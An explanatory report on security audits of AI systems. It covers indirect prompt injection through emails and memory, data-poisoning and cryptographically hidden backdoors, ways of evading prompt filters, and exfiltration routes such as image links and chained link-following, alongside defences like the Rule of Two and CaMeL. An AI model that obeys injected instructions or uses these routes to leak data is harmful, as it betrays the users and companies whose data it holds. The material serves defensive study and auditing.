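# Auditing AI systems for security: manipulation by attackers and exposure of sensitive data

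## What an audit of an AI system examines

An audit is an independent examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. The best-known kind, the financial audit, developed in the nineteenth century alongside foreign investment in American railways. Investors could not read the companies' books themselves, so they relied on auditors to do it. Similarly, a security auditor examines records, running systems and controls (measures to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as an access rule or a log) that customers never see, and judges whether they meet a standard, a law, a contract or the organisation's own promises.

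A security audit of an AI system examines whether an attacker can manipulate the system through the text, data and components it takes in, and whether the sensitive data that collects in and around it can reach people who have no right to it. Testing only the model, the trained program that generates the text, is not enough to answer either question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about a whole system from an examination of one component.

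### The parts of an AI system

The model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Developers fit the weights to training data, and the weights can retain some of that data accurately enough for someone to recover it. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model gets information specific to a request from the context, which is all the text it reads when producing an answer.

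The context comes from several sources. The company running the system writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which go in before any conversation begins. The user's request follows. Software also copies in matching passages from a retrieval store, which is a searchable collection of documents. Long-term memory adds notes that the system kept from earlier conversations.

Tools let the system take actions such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or sending a message. The model writes a command, and ordinary software carries it out using credentials, the passwords or access tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. An AI system that takes actions this way is called an agent. Logs record the system's inputs, its outputs and which tools ran. Outside providers may run any of these parts, and a company that buys an assistant often has one supplier for the model,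 another for document storage and a third for web search.

An AI office assistant might read an employee's mail, search company files and send messages. Similar products are already on sale. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, draws on a user's emails, files, chats and meetings, on the web and on attachments, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*. An employee in purchasing might ask the assistant to find out why a supplier's delivery is late, check the contract's terms on delays, and send the supplier a reply.

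| Stage | Parts at work | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Standing instructions, long-term memory, context | The application puts together the company's instructions, a saved note that this employee likes short replies, and the request |
| Finding the mail | Model weights, outside provider, mail tool, credentials | The context goes to the provider's servers; the model writes a search command; the application runs it with the employee's access rights and adds three messages to the context |
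| Checking the contract | Retrieval store | A search finds two passages on late delivery and copies them into the context |
| Writing the reply | Model weights, outside provider | The context, which now holds the mail and the contract passages, goes to the provider again, and the model drafts a reply |
| Sending it | Mail tool, credentials | The application checks the draft against company rules and sends it from the employee's account |
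| Afterwards | Logs, long-term memory | The application stores the exchange and a record of each tool call, and may save a new note |

The table has no row for the training data because training ended before the employee started using the system. The other rows resemble the sequence that Microsoft documents for Copilot, in which software adds the user's own data to the request, passes the result to the model and keeps the exchange in a chat history. Microsoft also runs security, compliance and privacy checks on the answer before the user sees it.

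By the end, passages from a confidential contract have been in the document store, the model's context, the provider's servers and quite possibly the log. An auditor who checks only the document store will miss most of the places they could leak from.

Microsoft states that Copilot can access only data that the signed-in user already has permission to open. This rule prevents a purchasing clerk from using Copilot to read the directors' minutes. It does not protect a payroll folder that somebody left open to all staff, or stop an outsider from getting Copilot to use the clerk's permissions for them.

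### How the two risks compound

Suppose an attacker wrote one of the three messages about the delivery. Below the pleasantries, the attacker included text telling the assistant to look up confidential prices and send them to an outside address. The message enters the context the same way as legitimate mail, and the model may follow the text as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never deals with the assistant directly.

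*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) likens an assistant in this position to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server, and the log shows only file accesses that the employee had the right to make.

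*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, lists the three conditions needed for this danger: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. The office assistant meets all three. Without access to private data, it might still send a foolish email, but the attacker couldn't steal the prices. If it couldn't send anything out, the hostile message could still spoil the summary that the employee reads, but the prices would stay inside the company. If no outsider's text could reach the context, the attacker would need another way in.

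Of these, the route by which data can leave the system is the easiest to overlook, because it can look as harmless as an email to oneself. In May 2026 Willison, who collects such cases in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, described a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening an email triggered a request to the outside site that could carry data, including ready-made download links to the user's files. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began to reach ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, addresses the same route by restricting outgoing network requests. It does not stop hostile text from entering the context, where it may still distort an answer.

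An audit that reviews each department separately can miss risks that arise when an AI assistant connects their systems. A company may have one team for mail filtering and another for file permissions, and both could pass review even though the assistant reads strangers' emails and also has access to the files.

### Audits, tests, questionnaires and certificates

People use the word "audit" for several activities whose results deserve different amounts of trust. The fullest definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms is a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the audit's criteria. An organisation can conduct an internal audit or have an outside party do the work.

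A penetration test is an attack on a system, carried out with permission. In one of the definitions under NIST's entry *penetration testing*, assessors try to get round a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the test to a visit to the doctor that finds high blood pressure before it does damage.

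Success in such a test used to mean getting into a server, an account or a database. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that for AI systems, success should also include making the system misbehave. By their definition, a tester has penetrated the office assistant if an attacker with stated means could feasibly get it to act against its purpose, for instance by mailing out the contract, even if every server stays secure. A single strange answer counts only if the tester can connect it to a feasible attack and to an objective that the system was supposed to protect.

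A red-team exercise is broader. NIST's entry *red team exercise* describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, so it tests the staff and their response as well as the software. The term has become looser in AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of it as structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation, and notes that the field has no agreed scope or criteria for it. Developers' own exercises range from comprehensive security assessments to checks of a single feature. A customer therefore learns little from a supplier's statement that it has "red-teamed" its assistant until the supplier says who attacked what, and for how long.

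Brundage and colleagues point out that all attack tests give better evidence of weakness than of security. If a tester breaks in easily, the defences will probably not hold against a real attacker of similar skill, but a better-funded attacker might succeed even where the tester fails.

A questionnaire doesn't test a system by attacking it, and often involves no outsider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes a first level at which a provider documents how its AI service implements a list of controls, without a third-party audit. The second level is certification, which involves an audit against a published standard, so the meaning of a certificate depends on what the standard covers. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers areas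 such as policy, roles, supplier oversight, monitoring and internal audit. A company could meet all of these requirements and still run an office assistant that follows instructions in a hostile email.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests, which produce observations about behaviour under particular conditions, from an audit, which has to judge whether the evidence is adequate for a stated claim and explain the limits of that judgement. The claim has to name the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the threshold for passing. "The assistant is secure" is too vague to meet any of these requirements. An auditor could instead assess the claim that the assistant, in its present configuration, will not send company files outside the firm when an attacker can only email an employee. To pass,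 the assistant would have to resist every attack in an agreed number of attempts.

Even then, the conclusion is not a guarantee. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap", in which the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while the auditor has agreed to give only "reasonable assurance".

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Financial auditing standards require sufficient and appropriate evidence. They also value corroboration, because evidence from different sources is less open to error or manipulation than evidence from a single source (*Frontiers in FinTech*, 2026). Auditors of AI systems have to weigh very mixed evidence.

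An auditor can argue from a system's design, using how the parts connect to work out what can happen. For example, if the assistant has no route to an outside address, no text in its context can make it send a file to one, provided the description of the design matches the running system. Experiments show whether chosen attacks work against a chosen version, and how often. Field measurements count weaknesses or exposures across services in use, so they indicate how common these are, but seldom how much harm they do. An incident report proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory and, if the investigation was good, shows how it happened. It can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many similar incidents went unnoticed. Surveys establish what people and companies say they do. A certificate establishes that an outside body checked particular controls against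 a particular standard at a particular time.

Experiments are the easiest of these to read too much into, whether or not they find a weakness. Model output varies from one run to the next, so Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) argue in *AVISE*, a framework for automated security tests, that testers should combine many runs under the same conditions rather than rely on one. A large number of runs has limits too. In August 2026, Willison reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in its coding agent.

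That is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks. Suppose the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all the attacks the agent will meet, and a fraction *p* of those attacks work. The chance that all 72 fail is (1 − *p*)^72, which drops to 5% when *p* reaches about 4%. So at 95% confidence, as many as one attack in 25 or so could still work. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random; they look for whatever the testers left out. Willison's suggested example was a malicious software package that the agent runs while testing a program.

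How much an auditor can find out depends on access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only send queries and observe the outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can inspect the model's weights and intermediate computations. With outside-the-box access, the auditor may also see code, documentation, data and internal test results. For the office assistant, outside-the-box access will often be more useful than access to the weights. For example, the auditor can't determine how long the provider keeps the contract passages by querying the assistant, and needs the retention settings, the storage records and an engineer willing to answer questions.

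Management can also sign a statement that the provider deletes everything after 30 days. Brundage and colleagues include such "written representations" among the sources an auditor may use, along with system logs and staff interviews, but the auditor is still relying on the company's word. An audit's assurance level indicates how much the auditor verified and how much they took on trust. Deeper access does not fix a badly framed audit. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) cites critiques of early audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which found that formal reports can remain weak when the criteria and tests are underspecified.

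Even good evidence describes the system only as it was when the evidence was collected. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. For example, a finding that depends on the office assistant having only one way to send data out no longer holds once IT turns on web browsing.

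## Why the design of AI systems lets attackers steer them

Most software keeps its commands separate from the data it processes, and attackers look for places where that separation fails. In SQL injection, a technique from the 1990s, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database treats anything typed into the field as data.

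Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. That text can include the company's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email. Developers can train a model to give some of the text priority, but this is a learned tendency that the model's design does not enforce.

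### How attackers get in

The simplest way for an attacker to steer an AI system is to type a message that contradicts the application's standing instructions. The application joins those instructions and the user's message into one context, and the model may follow the user's message instead. This is direct prompt injection. It overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules on what it may say or do. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes the two because developers who think it means jailbreaking tend to ignore it, since they regard an embarrassing answer as the model maker's problem.

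Indirect prompt injection, the method behind the hostile email about the late delivery, requires no access to the system. The attacker can also plant the text in a web page or a shared document, where it stays until a user's request brings it into the context. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. That attack works even if the system has no tools, since the attacker only wants a good score. Text planted in a retrieval store also has to resemble users' questions, or the search won't select it. It can then affect one user after another until somebody removes it.

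Long-term memory lets an injection outlast the conversation in which it arrived. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in which a hostile document or website got ChatGPT's macOS app to save the attacker's instructions among its memories of the user. In later conversations, those instructions caused the app to send the user's data to the attacker's server through an invisible image, the same kind of leak as in Copilot Cowork. Deleting the document would not have helped, because the instructions were already in the app's memory, which it treated as a record of the user's own preferences.

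Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it, by planting examples in its training data. This is called data poisoning, and it works because the training software fits the model's weights to the planted examples along with everything else. If the examples pair a trigger with a response the attacker has chosen, the model acquires a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until the trigger appears. The trigger may be a single odd word, which a defender can block after discovering it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that the trigger can also be a sentence structure or a writing style, in which case the attacker can produce a new trigger for every one the defender blocks.

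Classifiers are models that sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". An attacker can change the category a classifier assigns by making small changes to the input, even if nobody tampered with the model's training. In an image, the changes can be too faint to notice and still work, because tiny shifts in thousands of pixels add up. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, as a widespread problem in classifiers. The problem extends to language models because companies often use classifiers to screen their prompts.

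Tampered files and software components can harm a system without influencing the model's answers. Some model file formats can contain program code that runs when a computer opens the file. AI systems also depend on software packages from many outside authors. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, describe an attack on Ultralytics, a package for image recognition. The attackers exploited a flaw to publish versions containing hidden cryptocurrency miners. Some developers whose projects used the package discovered the attack when they noticed mining activity in their own applications.

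Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 753 posts in which developers discussed security problems in AI projects. Unsafe file loading and incompatible dependencies were among the most frequent problems. Developers had far fewer concrete fixes for problems in the models and data than for problems in the surrounding software, probably because programmers can't read and correct a model's billion weights as they would a faulty line of code.

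### The inseparability theorem

Better training has made models harder to manipulate. But *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that training can't stop prompt injection altogether, at least in models that process instructions and data together, as most current ones do.

Some of a model's decisions carry authority, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. A strict security requirement would let these decisions depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how someone has encoded it. Under this requirement, a model that refuses a request in plain English must also refuse it in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) or with a string of meaningless characters at the end. Researchers have already used such strings to make several models comply with requests they would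 otherwise refuse.

The argument begins with the question of whether a model can tell who wrote a piece of text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "send" gets the same embedding whether the company or a stranger wrote it. Imagine a detector that examines the model's internal numbers and guesses whether they came from trusted or untrusted text. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

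minimum error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the two kinds of text differ in the internal numbers they produce. It is 0 if both produce the same numbers equally often and 1 if they never produce the same ones. The best detector always picks the more likely source, so it makes mistakes only on numbers that both kinds of text can produce. With a distance of 0.98, the minimum error is ½ × (1 − 0.98) = 0.01, or 1%.

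This 1% is the share of cases in which the best possible detector gets the source wrong, not the share of attacks that succeed. Attackers can beat this average by writing text that closely resembles real instructions. But a model that mistakes a stranger's text for the company's may still refuse to follow it.

A model has to read an email to summarise it, and it reads through attention, which mixes information from across the context into the calculation of each new token. The same calculation produces the decision to call a tool, so untrusted text always has some way to influence that decision. Training can teach the model to resist, but it covers only a finite number of the unlimited phrasings an attacker could use. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared processing can guarantee that the security requirement holds for every input.

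The theorem assumes that all text passes through the same internal representation, that the architecture lacks a label of origin that attackers can't forge, and that the model itself makes the decisions that carry authority. It also assumes that the two kinds of text overlap inside the model. This is easy to confirm for single tokens. Depending on the model's vocabulary, 61.5% to 82.3% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. Deeper in the model, where each token's numbers also reflect the surrounding text, the overlap is only assumed. Pant and colleagues measured the distance between the two kinds of text in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that they separated in the early layers and then moved partly back together. However, the formula requires a total variation distance, and the statistic they used cannot be converted into one.

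Three kinds of design are exempt. A system could process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders that meet only at a controlled interface. It could use attention with hard barriers that keep untrusted text out of the parts of the calculation that make authoritative decisions, or it could leave those decisions to a program outside the model. Putting tags around the untrusted text doesn't qualify, because an attacker can type the same tags. A label built into the architecture would qualify if no user could write or alter it.

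The theorem rules out perfect prevention but not very low failure rates, as Pant and colleagues largely concede. A total variation distance of 0.999998 satisfies the theorem just as well as 0.98, and it leaves a minimum error of one in a million. The last step of the proof shows only that success on a finite set of phrasings can't guarantee success on the rest, not that one of the rest will fail. The security requirement is also so strict that a model could violate it harmlessly, for instance by refusing all base64 while accepting the same request in English. When Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small models, both models refused every time, although the attacks changed the length and wording of some answers.

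*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) contains a similar theorem with the same limitation. It shows that an attacker has a non-zero chance of defeating any learned separation of commands from data, but not how large that chance is.

A small chance of success matters more when an attacker can try more often. Willison considers blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will search for the remaining 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 300 attempts give about a 0.03% chance. An auditor therefore can't certify that a model of this kind is immune to prompt injection, but can report a failure rate for a stated attacker and number of attempts. The auditor can also certify that a particular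 decision is made outside the model, where the theorem does not apply.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has secretly built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and it sells this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the firm can hide such a backdoor so well that no feasible test will reveal it.

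One of their constructions works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a step that looks for a valid signature in the fine detail of the application and, if it finds one, gives the answer the firm wants. The bank could submit millions of test applications without producing a valid signature by chance. This hides the extra step only from black-box testing, since someone who read the classifier's code might notice it.

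Another kind of backdoor is undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights and the training data, though Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for some simple types of model, such as networks with a single hidden layer. Training normally starts from random numbers. The firm instead starts from numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then trains the model as usual. To find the pattern, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

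For one version, that problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption methods also rely on lattice problems, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of them. The attack would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Anthropic also said that three companion papers increase its confidence in lattices without special structure, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). These results don't give an auditor a practical way to find the backdoor.

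An auditor who receives a finished classifier from an untrusted supplier therefore can't certify that it has no backdoor. The auditor also can't certify that it resists adversarial examples, because a backdoored classifier in which every input has an adversarial example can be indistinguishable from one with no adversarial examples. The signature-based backdoor can also survive further training by the customer.

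The auditor may be able to certify the training process instead. The customer could supply the random numbers, or the supplier could prove that it drew them honestly and followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this approach suits a supplier who provides only computing power. Certification is considerably harder if the supplier also provides the expertise and chooses the procedure.

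Two later papers are more encouraging. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except for some sums that an attacker has spoiled. To add *x* and *y*, the defender picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. The attacker can't predict which sums the program will face, so if the defender repeats this several times with a new *u* each time, the most common answer is very probably right. The method also works for classifiers and other predictors if the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions or shallow decision trees. Most uses of language models don't meet this condition.

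Kaneko's result applies to language models, but to a weaker attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. This attacker has to teach the model to recognise the trigger. A defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

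However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and usually gets them only from red-teaming or after an incident. Kaneko also excludes attackers who can edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training. Who had access to the training run therefore matters a great deal to an auditor, because a dishonest supplier may leave no trace that anyone can find, whereas a defender can in principle reconstruct what an outsider did by poisoning labels.

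### Filters that are weaker than the model

Many companies put a filter in front of a model to catch hostile prompts. The filter has to use less computation than the model, or it would make more sense to use the filter as the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, which locks up a message quickly but can't be opened without a set amount of computation. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have enough to open it and can't tell that the prompt contains a puzzle.

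The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a malicious one among them. Under these assumptions, there are models that no such filter can protect. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct is contrived, since it has to recognise the puzzle, solve it and then follow the instructions inside, but they answer that contrived attacks in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that any model now in use has this weakness.

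*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different limit, which applies to filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. If a series of prompts changes gradually from harmless to harmful, a filter that leaves harmless prompts alone and treats similar prompts similarly must also leave the prompt at the borderline alone. Bhatt and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of this. They also prove that some clearly unsafe prompts get through if the danger rises steeply enough beyond the borderline. The theorem does not cover filters that reject prompts outright, checks on the model's output or changes to the model itself, and these make up most of the defences a company could buy.

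An auditor can therefore certify what share of a specified set of attacks a filter caught, but not that it will catch every attack. The time-lock argument is also a reason to check whether the model can interpret inputs that the filter can't. An attacker doesn't need cryptography to get past the filter if the model can read an encoding or a minority language that the filter was never trained on.

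### Enforcing separation outside the model

Ball and colleagues extend their argument to filters on a model's output, but note that such filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Judging whether an email is subtly misleading is hard, but an ordinary program can easily check whether it is going to an address outside the company, without interpreting the message. Several security designs rely on such checks.

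In the NCSC article, David C also uses the "confused deputy" comparison, but calls language models "inherently confusable". A programmer can usually repair a conventional confused deputy, but David C argues that the possibility of confusion will remain in a language model, so designers should limit what a confused model can do. On the related issue of permissions, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

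David C favours a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An AI office assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to the company's files until it had finished. This would prevent the theft of confidential prices, but it would also prevent the assistant from checking a supplier's message against the contract, which may be the reason the company bought it. The Record reported that the rule's originator acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

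Willison advises removing one of his three conditions for data theft, usually the way to send data out, because that is the easiest to give up. But OpenAI's head of security said that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which takes this approach, was not meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a broader design rule. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

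- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

A task that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't summarise the rest of the inbox. It could work without private data, but that would rule out most real mailboxes. Or it could require a person to check drafts to untrusted recipients before sending them, but then the user would have to do some of the work again.

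Human checks also become less reliable with repeated use. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, according to Willison. Meta says its rule can fail when users confirm a warning without thinking.

In an update to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison also objects that the Rule of Two treats an agent as safe if it reads untrusted text and can change things but has no private data. Such an agent can still do damage, for example by defacing a public web page. An auditor who finds that a system follows the rule therefore learns more about its protection against data theft than against sabotage.

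Fixed rules also have to block every route by which data can leave. Anthropic let its Claude chat assistant open only web addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared as links on pages it had already fetched. This was meant to stop the assistant from building addresses that contained private data. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around the restriction with a website on which the assistant spelled out personal details by following a series of links. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the assistant follow links from fetched pages, which also made it less useful for browsing.

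Data-flow tracking, also called information-flow control, allows finer rules. Software around the model labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and the labels stay with the data as it moves. Before a tool runs, a separate program checks the labels against a policy. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, a model writes a plan from the user's request before any outside text arrives. A program called an interpreter then carries out the plan step by step and enforces the policy. Willison welcomed CaMeL in 2025 as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". FIDES, a design from Microsoft researchers, tracks labels for both secrecy and trustworthiness.

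Suppose the office assistant labels the contract and the price list "internal". An injected instruction to send the prices to an outside address then fails, however the attacker phrases it. But the reply the employee asked for also fails if it quotes the contract's terms on late delivery. Someone has to authorise an exception, and deciding who may do so, and for which data, is an old and still difficult problem in computer security.

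The labels also spread. When a model has read several texts, there is no reliable way to tell which of them influenced a particular sentence in its output, so the system has to give the output the labels of every text. After a few steps, nearly every piece of data carries nearly every label, and the policy either blocks almost everything or needs so many exceptions that it protects very little. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion" and suggests measuring how much each input affects the output, but treats that as a research problem.

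The policy itself can also be wrong. Users state their wishes in ordinary language, such as "deal with the supplier", and a person or program has to translate them into exact permissions. An auditor can verify that the interpreter enforces the permissions as written, but has to judge separately whether they match what the company intended. Even correct permissions don't guarantee that the data is true, so the assistant can pass on a false delivery date from the supplier without breaking any rule.

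## Why AI systems gather sensitive data

A rule about where data may go helps only if the company knows where its data is. AI systems make data hard to track because they work better with more of it and several of their parts keep copies, as happened with the contract in the purchasing example.

Privacy researchers have concentrated on a few of these parts. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with models memorising training data or with cryptographic protection for chats, and less than 8% with leaks through agents or with models that infer or piece together facts about people. Mireshghallah and Li argue that the most pressing harms lie in the neglected areas, though a count of papers can't show that. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* similarly criticises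 policymakers, who focused on training data around 2017 and have since moved on to model weights.

### Where the data collects

Developers take much of their training data from the web, where people have published personal details and sometimes passwords. They also want real conversations, which show what users ask for and where the answers go wrong. Mireshghallah and Li report that by September 2025 all the major providers trained on consumers' chats unless the user opted out, while business customers had stronger protection. A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller collection, such as past letters to suppliers. Anyone who prepares the training or breaks into the storage can read these collections.

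Deleting a record from the training data does not change a model already trained on it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* tells consumers that their data stays in finished models and in training runs already under way. A record has no single location in the weights, so the surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without it. Until then, anyone who can query the model can try to recover the record.

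A retrieval store usually holds a company's own documents, cut into passages. Software computes one embedding for each passage, and the search compares it with the embedding of the user's question. The assistant can then quote a contract that was never in its training data. Employees can retrieve the passages by asking questions, and the company hosting the store may be able to read them directly. Deleting the original contract does not delete its passages and their embeddings, which are separate copies.

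The model needs the context only while answering, but providers often cache part of it so that the model doesn't have to process the same long instructions again for the next request. Logs last longer and may contain the question, the retrieved passages, the tool results and the answer together. Engineers use them to find faults, and providers use them to detect abuse. Courts can demand them too. Mireshghallah and Li report that in May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' chats, including those that users had deleted, because of a lawsuit by the *New York Times*.

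Long-term memory saves users from repeating themselves, but a saved note may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. An assistant keeps credentials, such as access tokens, so that employees don't have to sign in for every request. Credentials give access to the most data, since a single token may open a whole mailbox. An administrator can usually revoke a token in minutes, but this doesn't delete anything the assistant has already copied.

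How long data is stored depends on the provider and the feature. The table gives examples from OpenAI's rules for its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models), Anthropic's consumer rules and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store requests and answers after processing them.

| Data | How long it stays | Exceptions and limits |
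|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers in OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| Stored conversations, files, search indexes and fine-tuning data at OpenAI | Until the customer deletes them | Not eligible for zero data retention |
| Cached context at OpenAI | Up to 24 hours | Encrypted, on the machines that run the model |
| Business customers' saved chats at Anthropic | Up to 30 days after the customer deletes them | Up to 2 years if flagged as breaking the rules, and 5 years for data tied to feedback |
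| Consumers' chats used for training at Anthropic | Up to 5 years, with identifying details removed | Deletion does not affect models already trained |

A user can trigger one of the longer retention periods without realising it, for example by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, which counts as feedback. These periods also change. Mireshghallah and Li found in September 2025 that Anthropic kept feedback for up to ten years, but Anthropic now states five. An auditor therefore needs to record the date of the policy as well as the period.

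### Why accurate models memorise

A model's weights can retain individual records, even though developers want the model to learn general patterns. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) explained why this can be necessary. Most large datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, many of which appear only once. Some of these one-off examples represent a kind that will turn up again, so memorising them makes the model more accurate. Others are outliers that will almost never recur. The training algorithm can't distinguish the two from a single example, so the most accurate approach is to memorise both.

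Feldman measures memorisation by comparing two models, one trained with the example and one without it:

memorisation = P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it)

In one calculation, 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds, with the most common far more frequent than the rest. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind. A model that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which errs about 15% of the time when there are ten categories to choose from.

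This result concerns only an example's label, such as "invoice", which is rarely secret. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) showed in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that in some tasks an accurate model must retain nearly all the content of many one-off examples, including details that don't help it.

One of their tasks is simple text prediction. Suppose a model has to learn suppliers' eight-digit account numbers, and the training data contains one record for a supplier called Harlow, with the number 40719926. Later the model sees the name and the first few digits, and has to predict the next one. The digits are random, so other suppliers' numbers don't help the model predict them. If the model retains all eight digits, it is always right. If it retains four and guesses the others, its average accuracy falls to (4 + 4 × 0.1) / 8 = 55%.

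Suppose a clerk mistyped one digit in the record. With only one copy, the model cannot identify the wrong digit, so it has to retain the error too. The error gives no information about Harlow's real account number, only about this record.

Brown and colleagues prove a general version of this. If there are *n* examples of *d* bits each, any learning method with nearly the best possible accuracy must retain a fixed fraction of all *nd* bits, even though most of them are irrelevant to the task. But the proof depends on many kinds of example appearing exactly once. It also assumes that the different kinds are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language. And it shows that the model contains the information, but not that an attacker could extract it in a reasonable time.

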